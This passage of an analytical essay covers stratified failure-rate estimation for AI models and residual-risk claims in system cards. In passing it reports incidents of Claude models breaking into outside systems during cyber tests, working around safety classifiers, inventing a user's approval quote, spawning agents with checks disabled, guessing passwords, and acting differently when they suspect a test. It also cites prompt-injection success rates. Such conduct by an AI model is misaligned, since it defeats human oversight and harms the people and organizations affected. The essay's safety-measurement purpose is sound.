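A search needs enough observed failures. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the invented service would include about 50 from C, with five failures. If the method divided the sample into 15 equal clusters, the number Bissoto and colleagues used, each would contain 667 conversations. Even if one cluster contained all 50 conversations from C, the other 617 would bring the cluster's failure rate down to about 0.8%, compared with 10% in C alone. Using more clusters would separate C better but produce more false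 alarms.

A search can't find the excess failures in C's dialect if the grader misses them. It also can't reveal anything about people who aren't in the data, such as the business customers OpenAI left out of its sample. Developers can create new test questions to look for failures in these gaps, but not to estimate failure rates in real use. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that creates such questions automatically and clusters the failures it finds. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.864, but this may be partly because a larger number of failures is easier to divide into more clusters.

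The vectors may also leave out the trait that matters. A model that has learned to target a few users may respond to subtle hints of gullibility, while vectors from another model mainly reflect the conversation's topic. The targeted users' conversations would then be scattered among many clusters. Salaudeen and colleagues tried a search based on distances between such vectors, and it missed the reversals that their own method found. It might help to use the tested model's internal representations, as Zhang, Wald and colleagues did, because a model must represent a trait in some form to respond to it.

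### Asking users and specialists

People can sometimes name a failing group without any search. A dialect speaker may notice within a day that a chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, and a radiologist knows why a missing chest drain matters. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists ways to divide cases that specialists would want to check, including by tumor grade, previous treatment and scanner. Incident reports can reveal groups that neither users nor specialists would have predicted.

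Specialists can list only the groups they know about, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that new treatments or diseases can make any list out of date. People reviewing a model's mistakes may miss a rare pattern. Like the complaints discussed earlier, none of these sources can give a failure rate.

A suggested group gives the developer something specific to measure. Suppose several users complain that the model misunderstands their dialect. People who know the dialect label a few hundred conversations, and the developer uses those labels to train a classifier that recognizes 80% of conversations in the dialect. The developer then checks 100 random conversations that the classifier flagged and a speaker confirmed, and finds ten failures.

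The 10% estimate applies only to the dialect conversations that the classifier recognizes. The 20% it misses may use the dialect differently. Ignoring sampling error, the failure rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8%, if the missed conversations never fail, to 28%, if they always do. Narrowing this range would require a sample of unflagged conversations, but if the dialect makes up 0.5% of traffic, only about one in 1,000 unflagged conversations would be in the dialect.

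## Which claims about remaining risk the evidence supports

After sampling traffic, estimating failure rates by group and searching for unnamed groups, a developer still has to tell other people how much failure remains. This is a residual-risk claim, and developers often state it as a single percentage. Even when the percentage is accurate, readers may assume it covers more than it does, such as every user or next year's traffic.

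### Six claims, from an average to a guarantee

The claims below are ordered from narrowest to widest. In the formulas, p is a group's failure rate, w is its share, R is the overall failure rate, c is the ceiling the developer promises, and α is the smallest group share the promise covers.

| Claim | Formula | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average over stated past traffic | R ≤ c | A random sample of that traffic, graded by a stated rule | Failures the grader missed, or traffic left out of the sample |
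| A rate for each named group | p for each group, with an upper bound | Enough graded conversations from every group | Wrong group labels or biased samples |
| A ceiling for the worst named group | largest p ≤ c | An upper bound for every named group | One named group above c |
| An average that holds for every mix within stated limits | largest sum of (w × p) ≤ c | Group bounds, and good reasons for the limits on shares | A mix outside the limits, or group rates that change |
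| A ceiling for every group above a given share, named or not | R/α ≤ c | An upper bound on R | A failing group smaller than α or outside the sampled traffic |
| "The model does not do this" | probability of failure = 0 on every input | Something that makes the failure impossible | A single failure |

The claims are ordered by how much each covers, but the order is not a strict ranking. If no named group fails more than 5% of the time, no mix of those groups can either. A separate claim about mixes is still useful because limits on each group's share usually allow a much lower ceiling on the mix's failure rate.

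To bound the failure rate of the worst named group, a developer can calculate an ordinary 95% upper bound for each group and take the largest, without widening the bounds to allow for the number of groups. The largest bound is at least as high as the worst group's own bound, so it has at most a 5% chance of being below that group's true failure rate.

For a claim about every mix, the developer has to find the worst one. Suppose that next year A could have as little as 95% of the invented service's conversations, B between 1% and 3%, and C between 0.2% and 2%. The developer starts every group at its lowest share, then gives the remainder to the group with the highest failure rate until it reaches its limit, then to the next highest. C goes up to 2% and B to 3%, which leaves 95% for A:

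0.95 × 0.05% + 0.03 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.278%.

If each group's failure rate stays the same, no mix of users within these limits can raise the overall rate above 0.278%, about 2.4 times the current 0.114%.

A developer who knows only R can set a looser limit. Score each conversation 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If no conversation's weight in the total grows by more than a factor of k, then

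new rate = sum of (new weight × score) ≤ k × sum of (old weight × score) = k × R.

C's share could quadruple under the limits above, so k is 4 and the overall rate could reach at most 0.456%. This maximum is higher than 0.278% because the developer has to allow for the possibility that all the failures are in the part of the traffic that grows fastest.

Looking at one group alone is the most extreme way to change the mix of conversations. If the group accounts for a share α of conversations, its conversations become 1/α times as common and everyone else's disappear. Its failure rate can therefore be at most R/α, where R is the overall rate, which is the limit from the first section. We can use the overall rate alone to calculate a ceiling for every group above a given share, without knowing who is in the groups.

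The overall failure rate limits how high the rate can be in groups above a given size, but this limit is usually too high to reassure anyone. For groups with at least 0.5% of traffic, it is 200 times the overall rate, or 22.8% for the invented service. To promise that the failure rate is at most 1% in every such group, a developer would need an overall rate of at most 0.005%. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 60,000 random conversations without a failure. For groups with at least 0.1% of traffic, it takes about 300,000.

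No number of conversations without a particular failure can prove that a model never fails that way. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviors are "rare enough that no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well". A developer can sometimes make a failure impossible, for example by cutting off a model's internet access so that it can't attack real websites. The claim that the model won't attack them then depends on its access staying cut off.

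Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the barrier between Claude models and the internet was missing. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, with instructions describing the environment as a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

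### The same service, reported twice

Suppose the developer of the invented service grades 10,000 random conversations from one week and finds 11 failures. The pooled claim would be that 0.11% of that week's conversations failed and that, with 95% confidence, the true rate is at most 0.18%.

With almost the same amount of grading, the developer could instead draw 3,333 conversations from each group and publish a stratified report.

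| Group | Share | Conversations graded | Failures | Failure rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 3,333 | 2 | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| B | 1.5% | 3,333 | 33 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| C | 0.5% | 3,333 | 333 | 10.0% | 10.9% |

Weighting these rates by the groups' shares gives an overall rate of 0.12%. The two reports support the following claims, each with about 95% confidence.

| Claim | Pooled report | Stratified report |
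|---|---|---|
| Average over that week's traffic | At most 0.18% | At most 0.25% |
| Rate for each named group | None | 0.06%, 1.0% and 10.0% |
| Ceiling for the worst named group | 36% | 10.9% |
| Ceiling for any mix within the limits above | 0.73% | 0.41% |
| Ceiling for any group with at least 0.5% of traffic | 36% | 50% |
| "The model does not fail" | False | False |

The stratified report weakens the claim about the average failure rate, because only a third of the grading covered group A, which has 98% of the traffic. It also weakens the claim about unnamed groups, because the ceiling on their failure rate is the overall bound divided by 0.5%, so it rises with that bound. But it lowers the ceiling for the worst named group by more than two-thirds.

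The developer can avoid most of this trade-off by sampling 9,400 conversations from A and 300 each from B and C. The ceiling on the average failure rate would stay at about 0.18%, and the ceiling for C would be about 13%. Sorting the original random sample by group would also help, but it has only 50 conversations from C, so the ceiling for C would fall only to about 20%.

Better data on A, B and C doesn't rule out an unnamed group that cuts across all three and includes every failure. But it does limit the failure rate of a hidden group entirely within A. If that group made up 0.5% of all traffic, it could fail at most 37% of the time, even if it accounted for every failure that A's upper bound allows.

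### "Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, contains a pooled claim of this kind. Anthropic caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks. In one case, the model needed a user's approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation the user had never written. In others, it tried to launch more agents with their permission checks turned off. According to the summary, these cases occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" (single outputs from the model).

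This figure supports a claim about the average over past traffic, and that traffic is narrower than the summary suggests. Anthropic monitored its own internal use, including transcripts of evaluations, so the figure doesn't cover customers' use. If half of the completions came from evaluations and the model never misbehaved in those, the rate in employees' ordinary work could be almost 0.02%. An automated system counted the cases, and Anthropic publishes no detection rate for it next to the figure.

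Anthropic breaks the figure down by type of behavior but not by team, task or language. A kind of task that makes up 1% of the monitored completions could have a workaround rate of up to 1%. One that makes up 0.1% could have a rate of up to 10%, and one that makes up 0.01% could involve a workaround every time.

Workarounds are probably concentrated, because the model has nothing to work around in most completions. *Section 4a*, a summary of the assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, also gives a rate below 0.01%, and says workarounds were most common when the model lacked credentials or faced an outage. A rate among completions in which a check blocked the model, or a rate per task, would be more informative than a rate among all completions. If a typical task took 200 completions and no task had more than one workaround, up to 2% of tasks could include one.

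The setting can greatly affect how often a model such as Claude Mythos 5 fails. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 attempted workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate it called comparable to Mythos 5's. But in nine of 43 runs of one UK AI Security Institute test, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the task, and these affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on and the cyber safeguards were off.

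Nine of 43 is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%. The two figures count different behavior in different units, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who had seen only the first would not have expected the second.

Reusing the same threshold also hides trends, because the same sentence would describe a model with a rate of 0.009% and one with a rate of 0.0001%. Anthropic states that Fable 5.1's rate is probably below that of Mythos 5, but it doesn't publish either rate.

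An earlier card's wording is more informative. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that a safeguard against helping with frontier AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, "concentrated in fewer than 0.1%" of organizations. The safeguard would affect 30% of those organizations' use if they produced 0.1% of the traffic, but 1% if they were heavy users who produced 3% of it. The estimate describes a deliberate restriction, which Anthropic withdrew within 48 hours, but developers could report failures in the same form.

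### What recent system cards break down

For other tests, the Fable 5.1 card gives separate results for child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating. Anthropic tested harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, but it combined the languages in the two overall rates it published, one for the API and one for claude.ai.

Some of these breakdowns show large differences. Through the API with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests that posed a suicide or self-harm risk. In longer simulated conversations on the subject, it responded appropriately from start to finish only 60% of the time, give or take 14 percentage points. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the longer conversations are graded by different rules and give the model more chances to fail. Still, a developer building a companionship app would need to know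 about the 60% rate. With claude.ai's system prompt, that rate rose to 94%.

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) gives a clearer breakdown by type of task for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 7.1% of the time overall. The rate was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen.

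Anthropic doesn't publish the mix of tasks alongside these rates. If the overall rate is an average over the three kinds of task, these rates imply that screen-based tasks made up between 15% and 29% of the test. A customer whose agent works only through the screen should expect a rate more than three times the published overall rate.

The most informative breakdown in the Fable 5.1 card may be by which model answered the request. A safety filter passes the sensitive cybersecurity requests it detects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding test with a strong automated attacker, 56.87% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but all the successes came from the roughly 64% of requests that Opus 4.8 handled, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

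Splitting the result by model raises the failure rate to about 89% for requests passed to Opus 4.8 and lowers the upper bound to about 0.1% for requests that Fable 5.1 handled. That bound assumes the attempts were independent, but they may not have been, because the attacker used only 40 scenarios. The filter may also have left Fable 5.1 with the easier requests, so the split doesn't show how it would have handled the ones passed to Opus 4.8.

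Later cards add detail about topics and behavior more than about users. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 attributes a slight drop in the overall harmless rate mainly to requests about illegal substances. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists alignment topics for Mythos 5.2 that include sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to public software registries. Neither the summary nor the list groups these problems by who is affected.

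Failure rates measured in tests, including those in the Mythos 5.2 card, may not match the rates in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post argues that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests and real use are in effect two groups with different failure rates, and the audit measures only the rate in tests.

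OpenAI reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Separating the more severe flags is useful, but the comparison covers only OpenAI's own employees, and the halving doesn't show how often either model was flagged. Flags could also have become more common in one kind of task while the total fell. The strength of the evidence for an overall improvement depends on the number of flags. If the two models were equally prone to such behavior, a split at least as favorable to Astra as 10 flags against 20 would occur by chance about one time in 20, while one at least as favorable as 100 against 200 would almost never occur.

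### What official texts ask for

The main rules for frontier models don't require developers to publish failure rates by user group. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so bad advice to a small group of ordinary users probably wouldn't count.

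California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Separate incidents that each harmed one person in a small group would not meet that definition, even if they harmed a thousand people in total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents.

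Rules for AI with a specific use are more demanding. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to state, where appropriate, how well each system performs for the specific groups it is meant for. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that makers of AI medical devices report performance for subgroups of patients, such as those defined by age, sex, race or ethnicity. FDA guidance isn't binding, but companies usually need the agency's authorization to sell such devices.

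The difference is partly practical. A device that reads mammograms has a defined set of patients, so the maker and the regulator can agree on groups before testing. A general chatbot has no defined set of users, but its developer could still report on the languages it supports and the products it sells, much as a device maker reports on the patients its device is for.

### Objections to reporting by group

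If all failures are equally bad, total harm depends only on the number of failures, which is the overall rate times the amount of use. A developer who wants to reduce the total should then work on the group where the same effort prevents the most failures. In the invented service, halving C's failure rate would prevent 250 failures a week, and halving A's would prevent 245. If C were a tenth of its size, halving its rate would prevent only 25, and the developer could reasonably start with A.

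This is a good argument about where to spend effort, but a weaker one against publishing group rates, because the stratified report also includes the average. The developer needs the group rates to see that C, with 0.5% of conversations, offers as large a reduction in failures as A. Failures may also do more harm when the same people experience them repeatedly. A patient who gets ten wrong answers about a medicine could be much worse off than ten patients who each get one.

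Critics can also point out that anyone who splits the data into enough groups will find one with a high failure rate by chance, as in the search through 1,000 groups of B's conversations. At the extreme, a group made up of only the failed conversations has a failure rate of 100%.

The remedy is to choose the groups before grading, publish results for all of them and check any surprise on new conversations. Large differences between groups chosen in advance are hard to dismiss as luck. Contreras (2026), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, gave 20 models 25 prompts on each of ten topics. On average, the models gave safe answers to 95.7% of the prompts about misinformation and 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. With 500 answers per topic, luck can't explain the gap, although the prompts were written to provoke failures. With only 25 prompts per topic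 for each model, even a perfect score would leave an upper bound of 11% on a model's failure rate for that topic.

Privacy is a more serious problem. A developer has to infer which users are in crisis or are teenagers to report failure rates for those groups, and many users would object to a company keeping such a label on them. Publishing a rate for a very small group could also reveal something about its members.

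Developers can identify many useful groups, such as those defined by language, subject or tool, without personal information beyond the conversation itself. For sensitive traits, they can label a small random sample, keep the labels out of users' accounts and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. Developers can also recruit volunteers or simulate users, but the results then describe only the volunteers or the simulation. If no labels are acceptable, the overall failure rate provides the only upper limit on a group's failure rate.

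Finally, a rare failure can matter more than a common one. Breaking into a stranger's system, as Claude did in the four cybersecurity incidents, is serious even if it happens very rarely. Anthropic's widest search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test. That search found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000 transcripts.

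Severity can also change which group is worst off. Suppose a typical failure in A does ten times as much damage as one in C. A's 490 weekly failures would then do as much damage as 4,900 failures in C, which has 500. Breaking down each group's failures by severity would show this. For the most severe failures, though, most groups will have no cases, and investigating each incident will reveal more than comparing rates.

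### A weak spot or a learned disposition?

When failures follow a recognizable kind of user, the model may have learned to treat those users differently. It must be able to detect them from some cues, and its good behavior toward everyone else suggests that it could have treated them better. Training produced this pattern in the experiments on user feedback by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. This learned behavior is more worrying than the same number of random errors, because it could appear wherever the same cues do, and tests without those cues would miss it.

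But a high failure rate in one group has other possible causes. Suppose C's failures are all harmful advice in reply to questions written in a dialect. The model might misunderstand the dialect, or C's users might simply ask harder questions. Each explanation is compatible with a 10% failure rate, and grading more of C's conversations would only measure that rate more precisely. The developer has to change one thing at a time:

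| Explanation | C's questions, reworded in the standard language | Model's paraphrases of C's original questions | A's questions, reworded in C's dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor understanding of the dialect | Failures mostly disappear | Often wrong | Failures appear |
| Harder questions | Failures remain | Correct | Failures stay rare |
| Learned disposition toward people who write this way | Failures mostly disappear | Correct | Failures appear |

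A grader that wrongly flags replies to dialect questions would produce the same results as a model that had learned to answer them badly, so people who know the dialect would have to check the grades. The tests also can't show how a model acquired such a tendency. Training could have rewarded it, or it could be an accidental association, as CrowdStrike suggested for DeepSeek's insecure code.

Anthropic found that a small fraction of the tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate computers opened on a login screen without providing a password, which encouraged the model to guess common passwords. In separate test environments whose training versions didn't have this flaw, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every run and attempted more serious hacks in about 20% of runs. All the other Claude models in production also guessed credentials every time, so the test doesn't show how much of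 the guessing came from this training run.

The same arithmetic applies to groups defined by a feature of the task, such as a login screen, rather than by the user. If one completion in 20,000 involved such a screen and the model guessed every time, guesses would make up 0.005% of completions. That would fit within "fewer than 0.01%", even though the model would have failed every time it met a login screen.

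Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August argues that unknown, severe misalignment that is "pervasive" is very unlikely. For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report lists among its limitations that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.
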